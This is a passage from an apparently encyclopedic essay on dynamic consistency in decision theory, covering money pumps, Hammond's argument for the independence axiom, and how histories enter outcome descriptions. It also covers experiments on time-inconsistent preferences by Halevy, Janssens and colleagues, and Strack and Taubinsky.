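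*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes a requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to spend June in Italy should at some point work out how to get there, though this would not require her to keep preferring Italy.

### Weighing past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew takes a position between ignoring other selves and deferring to them. He wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would acquire as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that a person in this position should decide as a collective of selves with different values.

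In the simplest form, each self assigns a utility to each possible history, and the person chooses by the weighted average

V(h) = w₁ × U₁(h) + w₂ × U₂(h) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(h),

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. If chance is involved, the person averages V over the possible outcomes in the usual way. Giving the present self a weight of 1 makes all the others irrelevant.

With equal weights, the nobleman values giving to one side only at 5, giving to neither at 6 and giving to both at 4, so he keeps his money. If he instead gives his present self a weight of 0.8 at each age, he will donate at 60 whether or not he signed the contract at 20. If he signed, a second donation is worth 4 to him and stopping at one is worth 2. If he did not sign, donating is worth 8 and keeping his money is worth 6. He foresees this at 20, when signing is worth 4 to him and not signing is worth 2,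 so he signs. With these utilities, he wastes the inheritance whenever the present self's weight is above 0.6.

Giving some weight to other selves therefore does not guarantee consistency. The nobleman's preferences will agree at both ages if each self keeps the same weight as time passes, just as a discounter's preferences agree if each calendar date keeps the same weight. But a person may have good reason to change these weights as he ages. If Parfit is right that psychological connections weaken over time, it would be natural to give more distant selves less weight. Part of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights, including how much past values should count in a deathbed decision.

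The weights also mean nothing until the selves' utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying all the older nobleman's utilities by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged, but with equal weights it makes giving to the right the best choice. The same problem arises when comparing how much two people want something.

The decision may determine which self will live with the result, so asking only that self does not solve the problem. In a later paper on nudges (small changes to how choices are presented), Pettigrew discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values have changed.

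### What a sure loss proves

Rabinowicz argues that we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. Hedden makes the same point by noting that overrating one's own talents tends to make people happier and more successful, but that this does not make an accurate view of one's talents irrational.

Rabinowicz gives an example in which a reasonable person is sure to lose. The person thinks there is a one in five chance that somebody will brainwash her into giving a certain claim a probability of 1/2. She now thinks that if this happens, the claim will have a probability of 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets that are fair given her present probabilities. One costs 1 unit and pays 5 if she is brainwashed. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed.

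If she is not brainwashed, she loses 1. If she is, she gains 4 on the first bet, but then considers 10 a fair price for the other bet and sells it back at a loss of 5, so she still loses 1 overall. Foreseeing this does not prevent the loss if the bookmaker adds a tiny reward to each bet and will offer the last deal whatever she does earlier. Yet she is right not to trust the beliefs she would have after being brainwashed.

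As Rabinowicz acknowledges, this comparison does not apply directly to cyclic preferences, because someone who has them does not expect to get worse at judging. It fits the voucher agent better, if the agent has reason on day 0 to see its day-10 preference as a distortion. In that case, any fault occurs on day 10.

Rabinowicz also describes a couple who share their property and start with x. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter gives the wife y for x, then the husband z for y, then the wife x for z, charging a small fee each time. The couple end up with x again, minus the fees, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz concludes that control over one's later choices is desirable, as cooperation in a marriage is, but that rationality does not require it.

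Some preferences that most people share also lead to a sure loss. Hedden takes a case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty about a patient who prefers pain to be in the past and dislikes risk. A coin toss has decided whether she will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday only. She doesn't know which, and a drug will make her forget Tuesday.

| Pill | Effect on Thursday's surgery if she has surgery on both days | Effect if she has it on Thursday only |
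|---|---|---|
| Monday's | 29 minutes shorter | 31 minutes longer |
| Wednesday's | 30 minutes longer | 30 minutes shorter |

On Monday she faces either five hours of pain or three. The first pill narrows that gap by an hour and adds only a minute to the average, so she takes it. By Wednesday any pain from Tuesday no longer counts for her, so the three-hour case is now the one with more pain ahead. The second pill narrows the new gap without raising the average, so she takes that too. Together the pills guarantee her one extra minute of pain. That extra minute is only weak evidence that it is irrational to care more about future pain than past pain.

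Doody offers an explanation of why some losses still look irrational. In one example, a game-show contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then chooses a box to keep. One box holds a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She slightly prefers the beach and thinks she will probably keep preferring it, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind and goes skiing without the voucher. In another version, she prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise and puts the voucher in the box that has a five in six chance of holding the ranch holiday. The ranch holiday turns out to be in the other box, so she takes that box and loses the voucher.

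Both contestants made a reasonable bet and lost $50, but only the one who changed her mind seems foolish. Doody suggests that people want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves. The contestant who changed her mind could have hidden the change by taking the beach holiday, whereas the other could not hide her bad luck. Doody does not take a side on time-slice rationality, but if he is right, people have a present reason to appear consistent, which an agent that did not care about its story would lack.

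### Assumptions behind the pumps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different doubt about what money pumps establish. He argues that the "coherence theorems" often cited by writers on AI safety do not exist. These theorems are supposed to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with less than it could have had. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, gives the conditions on preferences under which we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility. Money-pump arguments, unlike that theorem, concern losses, but they require substantive assumptions about how agents choose.

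Hedden's main example is the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. He describes someone who violates it by having no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, even if $50 is added to either one. This person must first add $50 to one of the trips and then choose between them. They might add it to the scuba trip and then go on safari, although they could have had the safari with the $50.

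Thornley observes that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. Having turned down the safari with $50, he takes the scuba trip with $50. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences contain no cycles or similar failures of transitivity and that it foresees its later offers and choices. This matters for the other conditions too, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for each of them assume that the agent has no gaps in its preferences.

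Defenders of money pumps can accept that the pumps rest on assumptions. Once we state the assumptions, we can sometimes prove that the agent will lose, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do for their pump with the upfront payment. Whether the assumptions hold for real agents is still in dispute.

They can also use Gustafsson's objection about Abraham against the policy, because the safari with $50 is no longer available when the traveller chooses a trip. Thornley needs only the weaker claim that a sensible agent could adopt the policy, since the agent loses nothing by its own standards in doing so.

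Another reply is that the policy makes the traveller act as if he had formed a preference, because after adding the money to the scuba trip he will reliably take that trip. Over many such choices, he might come to behave like someone without gaps in his preferences. But his preferences have not changed, and if he faced the same two trips without that history, he could choose either.

The policy does not help the voucher agent, because Thornley's proof assumes that preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. In the second voucher pump, the agent can pay 0.4 on day 0 to keep L without facing the seller's later offer. If it refuses, then on day 10 the option it turned down is worth 6.6 to it, while swapping L for S and paying the fee is worth 7.5, so the policy permits the swap. The agent foresees this on day 0, so it pays the 0.4.

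## Whether the past belongs in the description of an outcome

Thornley's traveller avoids a loss by remembering which trips he has turned down, and a resolute agent avoids one by remembering its plan. Someone without that past might choose differently from the same options. An agent could instead count the past as part of each option, so that a safari becomes a different outcome for someone who has already refused the same safari with $50 added. If this is legitimate, many agents that seem to contradict themselves do not. The issue is clearest in choices that involve chance, because preferences can reverse in these choices even if the agent isn't impatient.

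### Good luck that reverses a plan

A man prefers 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but he prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used these amounts in 1979 in a variation on a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. The man likes the certainty in the first pair, but in the second he will probably get nothing either way, so he chooses the larger prize.

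Now suppose he has a 25 per cent chance of being allowed to choose between 3,000 dollars for certain and the 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Planning to gamble gives him a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of 4,000, while planning to take the certain money gives him a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. He therefore plans to gamble. But if he gets the choice, he faces the first pair and prefers the 3,000.

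He learns something new when he gets lucky, but this doesn't justify his reversal the way new information did for Strack and Taubinsky's snackers, because his plan already specified what to do if he was lucky.

Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both of his preferences. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0. The first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

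A seller can exploit the reversal with a money pump that Gustafsson describes in general form. Suppose the man holds a ticket for the gamble, which gives him a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars overall. If he is lucky in the first stage, the seller will offer him 3,000 dollars for the ticket. He knows that he would accept, so the ticket amounts to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 dollars. He likes that less, so he pays 10 dollars in advance to have the offer withdrawn. He then has the ticket he started with and is 10 dollars poorer whatever happens. The second voucher pump worked in the same way, as did Elga and Gustafsson's pump for ambiguity-averse agents.

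### Hammond's argument for independence

The man violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axiom requires, for all prospects A, B and C and every probability p above 0 and below 1, that

A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

In his case, A is 3,000 dollars, B is the 80 per cent chance of 4,000, C is nothing, and p is 0.25. Mixing both options with the same chance of nothing should not change the preference between them, but it does.

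The statistician Leonard Savage had preferences of this kind himself, and decided that they were a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes his comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems small. Then the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Both options include the price of the car, just as both lotteries include the chance of nothing, and Savage thought that neither should affect the choice.

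Savage's example will not persuade someone who studies the lotteries and still wants to keep both original choices. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) offers such a person an argument about behaviour in decision trees. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond hoped to settle much of the controversy by drawing out what follows from valuing acts by their consequences, an assumption decision theorists hardly ever questioned.

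Hammond considers a rule that picks out the acceptable options, always at least one, at every choice point in every finite tree. He places two main requirements on it. The first is that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, even if the trees differ in shape. The second, separability, is that the rule must pick out the same options in a subtree (the part of a tree that follows from some point) as it would if the subtree were the whole problem.

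The independence axiom follows in four steps.

1. Offer the agent a plain choice between A and B, and suppose that only A is acceptable.
2. Put the same choice behind a chance event, so that the agent reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets C. By separability, only A is acceptable if the agent reaches the choice. Its behaviour in this tree therefore produces the lottery pA + (1 − p)C.
3. Now offer a single choice, at the outset, between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. These are the same two lotteries that the agent could reach in step 2 by planning to choose A or B. Since the achievable consequences are the same, only the lottery with A is acceptable here too.
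4. By the same reasoning, if only B is acceptable in the plain choice, only the lottery with B is acceptable, and if both options are acceptable, so are both lotteries. There are no other possibilities, so the ranking of A and B always matches the ranking of the lotteries.

Hammond's argument requires the chance p to be above zero. If the agent had no chance of reaching the choice in step 2, both plans would produce C, so both would be acceptable. By separability, A and B would then both be acceptable in the plain choice. Since A and B could be any options, the agent would have to be indifferent between everything. Hammond's earlier framework therefore excluded events with zero probability. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond tried to fill this gap with probabilities smaller than any ordinary positive number.

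The man with the lottery can give up either demand.

| How he chooses | Plain choice | Choice reached by a 25% chance | Choice between the two lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 3,000 | 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
| Resolute | 3,000 | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |

A sophisticated chooser satisfies separability. He takes the 3,000 whenever he reaches that choice, so he ends up with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 in one tree and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in another, although he could have had either lottery in both trees. A resolute chooser gets the same result from the same available lotteries, whatever the shape of the tree, but he chooses differently in a subtree than he would if it were the whole problem.

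The word "consequentialism" is confusing here because Hammond uses it for his demand about equal opportunities, while Jaffray uses it for separability. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* adds that Hammond's informal statement that decisions should be valued by the gambles they produce is stronger than his only mathematical definition. The steps above need only the weaker, mathematical version.

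### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up separability. Once the man has been lucky, the 75 per cent risk of getting nothing is over, and under Hammond's premises it no longer matters. Machina replies that the man has borne that risk, much as he might have consumed a meal, and that people's attitudes to a further risk can depend on the risks they have already run.

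In Machina's example, a mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one of them herself. This violates independence, which implies that if she is indifferent between the children, replacing Benjamin with Abigail in half of the cases should make no difference to her. But that replacement turns "Benjamin gets the treat" into a coin toss, which she prefers.

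Suppose the coin lands heads, so the treat should go to Abigail. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before the toss and would prefer to toss again, and this would be true after every toss, whichever child it favoured. Machina's mother remembers the first toss and gives Abigail the treat, because tossing again after heads but not after tails would give Benjamin three chances in four overall, which is less fair than the procedure she chose.

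Suppose an agent has reached a choice by an event of probability p, and would otherwise have had C. On Machina's approach, the agent then ranks X above Y exactly when, at the outset, it ranked pX + (1 − p)C above pY + (1 − p)C. Its later preferences agree with its plan because the plan determines them. Even after he has reached the choice, the man with the lottery compares a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, so he gambles as he intended. He would refuse the seller's offer anyway, so the seller can no longer charge him for withdrawing it.

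He and Zhou report that later work has developed this idea into a general theory of preferences that adjust over time in whatever way consistency requires. But Jaffray points out that without separability, an agent can no longer solve a decision tree by finding the best choice at each late point and working backwards, because the best choice there depends on risks the agent ran earlier.

The agent also has to decide when the decision tree began. If the man needed luck last week to enter the draw, he must decide whether to count that risk too. Each earlier risk he counts lowers the chance of a prize as measured from the start of the tree, and people like him are less drawn to certainty when every prize is unlikely, so where he starts the tree can determine whether he gambles. Agents that fix their discount weights on a particular day face the same difficulty in choosing that day.

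A critic may say that the man can have the 3,000 dollars, and that a risk that came to nothing is no reason to turn them down. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that his behavior in these trees does not show that he is irrational if he values facing one spread of chances rather than another for its own sake, and not only for the money it may bring.

Gustafsson agrees that the mother should give Abigail the treat, but thinks she can do so without giving up separability. She must care about fairness, or she would not bother with the coin, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes for her. After heads, she can give the treat to Abigail fairly or to Benjamin unfairly, and she prefers the first. Her choice then depends only on what can still happen, provided that the description of each outcome includes whether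 the child who gets the treat won it.

Machina and Gustafsson recommend the same action here, and both make it depend on how the coin landed. Machina lets that fact affect the ranking of the remaining outcomes, whereas Gustafsson includes it in the description of the outcomes. Their recommendations differ when it is hard to name any feature, such as fairness, that the earlier risk has given to the money, as with the man and his lottery.

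### Putting the past into the outcome

Regret might be such a feature. Hammond accepts that it can matter and requires only that it count as a consequence. According to an online summary of his 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sunk costs and even the decision process must also be included in the consequences if they ought to affect the decision. A language model wrote the summary, but the person who posted it reports that Hammond called it very good.

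Suppose a different man has a utility of 1 for every 1,000 dollars and 0 for getting nothing, but if he gets nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 dollars, he feels so bad that the outcome has a utility of −2. The certain money has a utility of 3, and the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so he takes the certain money. In a direct choice between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 dollars, he has nothing to regret. He prefers the first, because its expected utility is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and that of the second is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. He has the same preferences as the man who violated independence, but he is maximising expected utility.

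If he has a 25 per cent chance of being offered the choice, he plans to take the 3,000, because 0.25 × 3 is more than 0.25 × 2.8. If he is then offered the choice, he takes the 3,000 as planned, so the fuller description removes the reversal.

He will still pay the seller 10 dollars to withdraw the offer for his ticket. With no offer, the ticket is worth 0.8, or 0.79 after the fee. If he doesn't pay, he can get 0.75 by selling the ticket when the offer comes, or 0.7 by refusing and risking regret. The man without regrets could have kept what he paid for by refusing both of the seller's offers, but this man could not, because refusing 3,000 dollars would have exposed him to the regret he is paying to avoid. Someone who saw only this purchase could not tell whether the man was being exploited or buying peace of mind. It would help to ask each man beforehand what he would want himself to do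 if the offer came. The man without regrets would want himself to refuse, although he knows he won't, while the man who dreads regret would want himself to accept.

The description of an outcome can include other parts of the past in the same way. In the money pump where payment comes first, suppose the academic plans to refuse all three of the dean's offers. At the last offer he prefers C to A, but he might also prefer "A, having kept my plan" to "C, having broken it". He would then keep A without paying and without choosing against his preferences.

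The voucher agent could do this too. On day 10 it prefers S to L by 1 unit, so it will keep L if having kept its plan is worth more than 1 unit to it. It needs no ropes or stamps, and a sophisticated agent could rely on itself to wait. But an agent that values keeping any plan it has made will also keep one it made through a clerical error, unless it would lose more by doing so than keeping the plan is worth to it.

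Gustafsson, following John Broome, objects that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. The academic may have had good reasons to plan to refuse the dean's offers, but those reasons no longer apply at the third offer. The objection is weaker against the voucher agent, which did prefer L to S when it made its plan.

An agent might instead care about not having been exploited. In the ordinary pump, the academic has traded his way from A to B and can now pay 20 dollars to get A back. He might refuse because he considers "A for 20 dollars, when I could have kept it for nothing" worse than B. Gustafsson objects that this treats a sunk cost as a reason. It was foolish to give up A when he could have kept it for free, but it is not irrational to pay for something one can no longer have for free.

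One might reply that the academic has sunk nothing when the dean asks for payment first, since he still has A and could refuse to pay to avoid being exploited. Gustafsson answers that once the academic has refused, he can no longer be exploited, so his ordinary preferences apply to the later offers and he takes B. Refusing therefore leaves him with B, which he likes less than A minus 20 dollars, rather than with A for free.

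The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1993 that people may sometimes honour sunk costs, though Gustafsson thinks a later reply refutes him. The past is also distinct from its later effects. If the academic's colleagues will laugh at him for paying the dean, their laughter is still to come, so he can weigh it like any other consequence.

### Descriptions that excuse everything

If any fact about the past can distinguish two outcomes, cyclic preferences disappear. For example, if the academic describes each contract by the one he turned down to get it, his three preferences no longer form a cycle.

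- He prefers "A instead of B" to "B instead of A".
- He prefers "B instead of C" to "C instead of B".
- He prefers "C instead of A" to "A instead of C".

These involve six different outcomes, so there is no cycle. The same trick removes violations of independence, because a prize in one lottery can always count as a different prize in another. Gustafsson reports Broome's conclusion that the requirements of rationality are "toothless" unless there are limits on what people can rationally care about.

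Including the decision process in the consequences also damages Hammond's argument, because it rules out some of the trees that his proof uses. Hammond assumes that his rule covers every possible tree, with any of the consequences at its ends. But "nothing, after turning down a certain 3,000" can't be at the end of a tree in which nobody offers a certain 3,000. Step 3 moves consequences from a tree with two stages to one with a single choice, which is impossible if the consequences include the shape of the tree. Gustafsson recognises the same problem for his own money pumps, and this is one reason he wants to restrict what a rational agent may care about.

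Participants in online forums have raised a similar objection to utility functions over whole histories. In the discussion of the green and red shirts, the critic of this approach complained that someone's preferences could look completely different at every moment without violating the theory, because it treats each history as a single item, without regard to its parts.

Another participant, in a separate discussion, pointed out that for any way of behaving, we can construct a utility function that the behaviour maximises. For example, we can give a history a utility of 1 if every choice in it is the one the agent would actually make, and 0 otherwise. By this function, the academic who pays the dean 60 dollars and ends up with contract A has achieved the best possible result.

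This shows that behaviour alone never refutes the claim that an agent maximises some utility function over histories, but not that the academic has the utility function we constructed. If we ask him whether he would rather have contract A and his 60 dollars, he will say yes. So independence and the ban on cycles still restrict him, because they apply to what he wants, and his trades aren't our only evidence of that.

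One defender of including histories in outcomes replied roughly that a money-pump argument only needs an agent whose preferences do not depend on the trades it makes in the pump. Most people's preferences about contracts and shirts are like this. Somebody who enjoyed paying to go from A to B to C and back would not be exploited by doing so, but his other preferences, perhaps about whether to do it again next month, could also contain a cycle.

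Another defender argued that the cycle can occur within the agent's deliberation. Suppose a person provisionally settles on A. He thinks of C and prefers it, then thinks of B and prefers that, and then remembers A, which he prefers to B. He will repeat the cycle until he gives up, losing time he could have spent thinking. This version needs no seller, and because the cycle is in the preferences he uses to deliberate, an outsider cannot explain it away by redescribing what he finally does.

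The same defender suggested making predictions by assuming that an agent's utility function is simple. The academic's interest in salary and prestige can be described in a sentence, but the function that rewards him for whatever he does is just a list of his actions. The participants were partly interested in how to predict highly capable AI systems, and the defender thought that simple goals would often predict such agents better than simple habits. That may be true, but the money pumps don't establish it, because simplicity plays no part in them, and the defender was not sure what argument would establish it.

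### What may distinguish two outcomes

The most permissive limit on the description of an outcome is to include whatever the agent cares about and nothing else. Gustafsson starts from this when he defines a final outcome as a description that captures everything the agent cares about. This limit prevents a theorist from inventing a concern to save an agent from a charge of inconsistency, but it allows any concern the agent really has, however strange. The academic may sincerely care which contract he turned down, in which case the description with six outcomes is accurate and his preferences don't form a cycle.

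Even so, a sincere concern affects a person's other choices. The man who dreads regret plans to take the 3,000 dollars, and would pay to avoid the offer. If someone claims to dread regret but plans to gamble, we have reason to doubt him.

Gustafsson adopts a stricter limit, under which we may distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This allows the mother's distinction between a treat given fairly and one given unfairly. It rules out distinguishing outcomes by whether the person kept a plan, if Gustafsson is right that keeping a plan is not worth caring about for its own sake. He acknowledges that the restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would accept any consistent preferences.

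The axioms now have force, but part of it comes from a judgement about what matters, and the two sides disagree about that judgement. A defender of resolute choice may think that being someone who does what he decided to do has value, and will put "having kept my plan" on the list of things worth caring about. Gustafsson can deny that it belongs there, but he cannot use a money pump to prove it, because whether the academic was pumped depends on what is on the list.

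A third possibility is to describe an outcome only by its dated payments and the experiences that come with them. This would be easier to check, and it would still cover regret that the agent feels, or a glass of wine that is less enjoyable because the agent had one the day before. Keeping a plan would count only if the agent felt bad about breaking it.

| What the outcome records | Whatever the agent cares about | What is rational to care about, on Gustafsson's view | Payments, dates and experiences |
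|---|---|---|---|
| The treat went to a child fairly | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody feels the difference |
| The agent kept its plan | If it cares | No | Only if breaking the plan hurts |
| The agent was exploited | If it cares | No | Only if it feels foolish |

The example of the mother shows the problem with limiting the description of an outcome to experiences. Suppose she could choose a child herself and convince both children, and later herself, that she had tossed a coin. Nobody would feel any difference. If only experiences count, she has no reason to toss a real coin. Yet she may care about treating her children fairly, not just about everyone believing that she did, and it is hard to see why that preference should count as irrational.

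The permissive limit seems the best of the three for testing whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, because under it we accept the agent's concerns as they are. Someone whose concerns are odd but consistent passes the test. To criticise that person, we have to argue that the concerns themselves are unreasonable, as Gustafsson does, and not just that they lead to a loss.

None of these limits makes the voucher agent, as first described, dynamically consistent, because the agent ranks the same two complete histories differently on day 0 and day 10. We can include in each history whether the agent kept or broke its plan, but we must describe the histories the same way on both days. This removes the inconsistency only if the agent cares enough about keeping its plan to rank waiting first on day 10 as well.

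## What people do and what sellers gain

The example states the voucher agent's preferences, but economists have to infer real people's preferences from their choices. What people choose on a single day is a poor guide to whether they will keep to a plan.

### Three switching points

Halevy tested his three conditions on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who could collect their payments at weekly tutorials. Each line of a list offered a choice between 100 dollars now and another sum a week later, with the later sum rising from 99 to 110 dollars in one-dollar steps. A student's switching point is the lowest later sum for which the student would wait. For example, a student who prefers 100 dollars now to 103 a week later, but would wait for 104, has a switching point of 104.

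He collected three of these from each student:

- x₁, for a payment now or a week later
- x₂, for a payment in four weeks or in five, chosen on the same day as x₁
- x₃, for the same two dates as x₂, chosen when the fourth week arrived

A student's preferences are stationary if x₁ = x₂, time invariant if x₁ = x₃, and time consistent if x₂ = x₃. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice counted, which gave the students a reason to take both seriously. They might have hedged by choosing the same way twice, so Halevy ran a second experiment with a five-week gap. Those students did not know that they would face the same choice again, and only their later choices counted for the later dates.

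| Conditions satisfied | Example of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 103, 103, 103 | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 104, 102, 104 | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 102, 102, 104 | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 104, 102, 102 | 15 | 3 |
| None | 103, 102, 105 | 24 | 16 |

Counted this way, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second were time consistent. The shares rise to 60 and 56 per cent if we ignore differences of one dollar, as Halevy does when he says that more than half were consistent. This is reasonable, because a student who is indifferent between two payments may circle either. In the main experiment, about three-quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences. So did 41 per cent of the inconsistent students, or about half if we ignore one-dollar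 differences.

Most earlier experiments stopped after the first day, when a researcher can compare only x₁ and x₂. In the main experiment, a researcher relying on that comparison would have classified 66 students as consistent, although 25 of them later changed their minds. The other 51 would have been classified as inconsistent, including 15 who kept to their choices. In total, 40 of the 117 students, about a third, would have been misclassified. Inferring inconsistent preferences from non-stationary ones requires time invariance, which more than half of the students violated.

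Most of the violations also didn't look like those of the voucher agent, which has a present bias, meaning that it gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Only 22 of the 51 students with non-stationary preferences were more impatient about the present than about the future. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less willing to wait once the sooner payment was immediate and 24 became more willing, a split that Halevy could not statistically distinguish from an even one.

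Shortage of cash may explain some of the changes. In the main experiment, 25 students took the 100 dollars on every line of at least one list with an immediate payment, and 18 of them were among the 37 who became less willing to wait. Distrust may explain others. A student who doubts that the experimenter will come back with the money has a reason to take it today, but she may be content to wait from week four to week five, since an experimenter who turns up in week four will probably turn up in week five. Her preferences are non-stationary, but she doesn't change her mind.

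Halevy's *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (2015) describes an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. In 2009 he tested 58 students with 10-dollar payments, in two groups a week apart. Four of the 28 students in the group that started first were consistent but not stationary, compared with none of the 30 in the other group. Halevy suspected that the students had come to trust the experimenters over time, though the groups are too small to show whether he was right. Because of this suspicion, he posted the consent form two days in advance in the later experiments.

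### Vouchers in Nigeria

In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) studied people who, unlike students in Vancouver, often could not borrow a little money when they needed it. They gave each of 240 adults from farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria, ten vouchers to divide between two dates a month apart. Each voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the sooner one. A person could earn at most 2,000 naira, about three days' pay for those with jobs.

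On the first visit, participants divided vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and between two and three months from now. Two months later the interviewers returned unannounced, showed each person the second of these choices, and let them change it.

About 44 per cent changed their allocation. Of all the participants, 37 per cent satisfied all three of Halevy's conditions and 24 per cent violated both stationarity and time consistency. The remaining 39 per cent violated only one of the two, so an interviewer who visited only once would have misclassified them. Only 10 per cent showed present bias on both tests.

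These results closely resemble those from Vancouver, but they may overstate how consistent people were. Of the 240 participants, 140 put all ten vouchers on the same date in at least two of the three choices, and somebody who does this can become a little more or less patient without moving a voucher. Among the other 100, only 12 per cent satisfied both stationarity and time consistency, though leaving out the 140 also removes people who really were consistent. Showing participants their earlier choice may have encouraged some to repeat it. Because the earliest payment was always a day away, the experiment could not detect a special preference for immediate payment.

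Janssens and colleagues also had weekly records of the households' finances. They picked out people who had trouble borrowing and whose household wealth had fallen by more than 80 per cent between the visits. Of these, 47 per cent moved vouchers to the sooner date on the second visit without having shown a present bias on the first, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else.

Halevy's test counts these people as time inconsistent, but their preferences may not have shifted. A farmer who unexpectedly loses most of his savings has new information. If the interviewers had asked him on the first visit what he would want if that happened, he might have said he would want the money sooner.

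### What a reversal can prove

Strack and Taubinsky show that this problem affects nearly every experiment in which people choose in advance and then choose again. Suppose 100 people have the preferences in their snack example, and one in five will have eaten too much on the day and will want the healthy snack. If 62 of them already know a week ahead how they will feel, about 12 of those 62 will choose the healthy snack and 50 the unhealthy one, and none of them will want to switch.

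The other 38 don't know, so they all choose the healthy snack, which is better for them on average. This brings the number who choose it in advance to 50. On the day, about 8 of the 38 have eaten too much and keep the healthy snack, while the other 30 switch. The number who want the healthy snack falls from 50 to 20, and every switch is towards the unhealthy snack, even though everyone is time consistent. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found almost the same percentages in a 1998 experiment that economists often cite as a standard case of preference reversal.

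Strack and Taubinsky identify the data that would rule out a consistent agent when options lie along a line, such as hours of work. They assume that on the day each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the researcher knows the person's complete ranking in advance, the data rule out consistency only if the person ranks A above B beforehand but ranks B above A on the day, whatever has happened in between. In the snack example, all 38 of the uncertain people would have had to switch, but only 30 did. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type with such a result.

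The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how biased people are. In one example, a person plans to divide a task equally between two days, and his cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. When the first day comes, he does 45 per cent of the task on average, with some variation. A researcher wants to estimate β, the weight the person puts on later costs, where 1 means no bias and anything lower means a present bias.

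| What the researcher assumes | Estimate of β |
|---|---|
| The difficulty of each day is unrelated to the other's, and he learns both on the first day | 0.82 |
| He learns only the first day's difficulty, and expects half of any unusual difficulty to carry over | 0.56 |
| He learns only the first day's difficulty, and expects any unusual difficulty to grow by half | 1.53 |

The fractions in the table apply to the logarithm of difficulty. All three assumptions fit the observed choices perfectly, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the person favours the present or the future.

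A researcher could avoid the problem by showing that little happens between the two choices. If little does happen, the same people should reverse their choices in the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food experiment that Sally Sadoff and colleagues ran twice with the same people. The correlation between people's tendencies to switch to less healthy food the first time and the second was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation.

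Pricing the options works better. Suppose that a week ahead someone would give up 1 dollar, payable much later, to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, she would give up 5 dollars for the healthy snack one time in five, and would otherwise give up 1 dollar for the unhealthy one. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20 dollars more to her. A consistent person who predicted her appetite correctly would have offered 20 cents in advance. She offered 1 dollar, so she is inconsistent.

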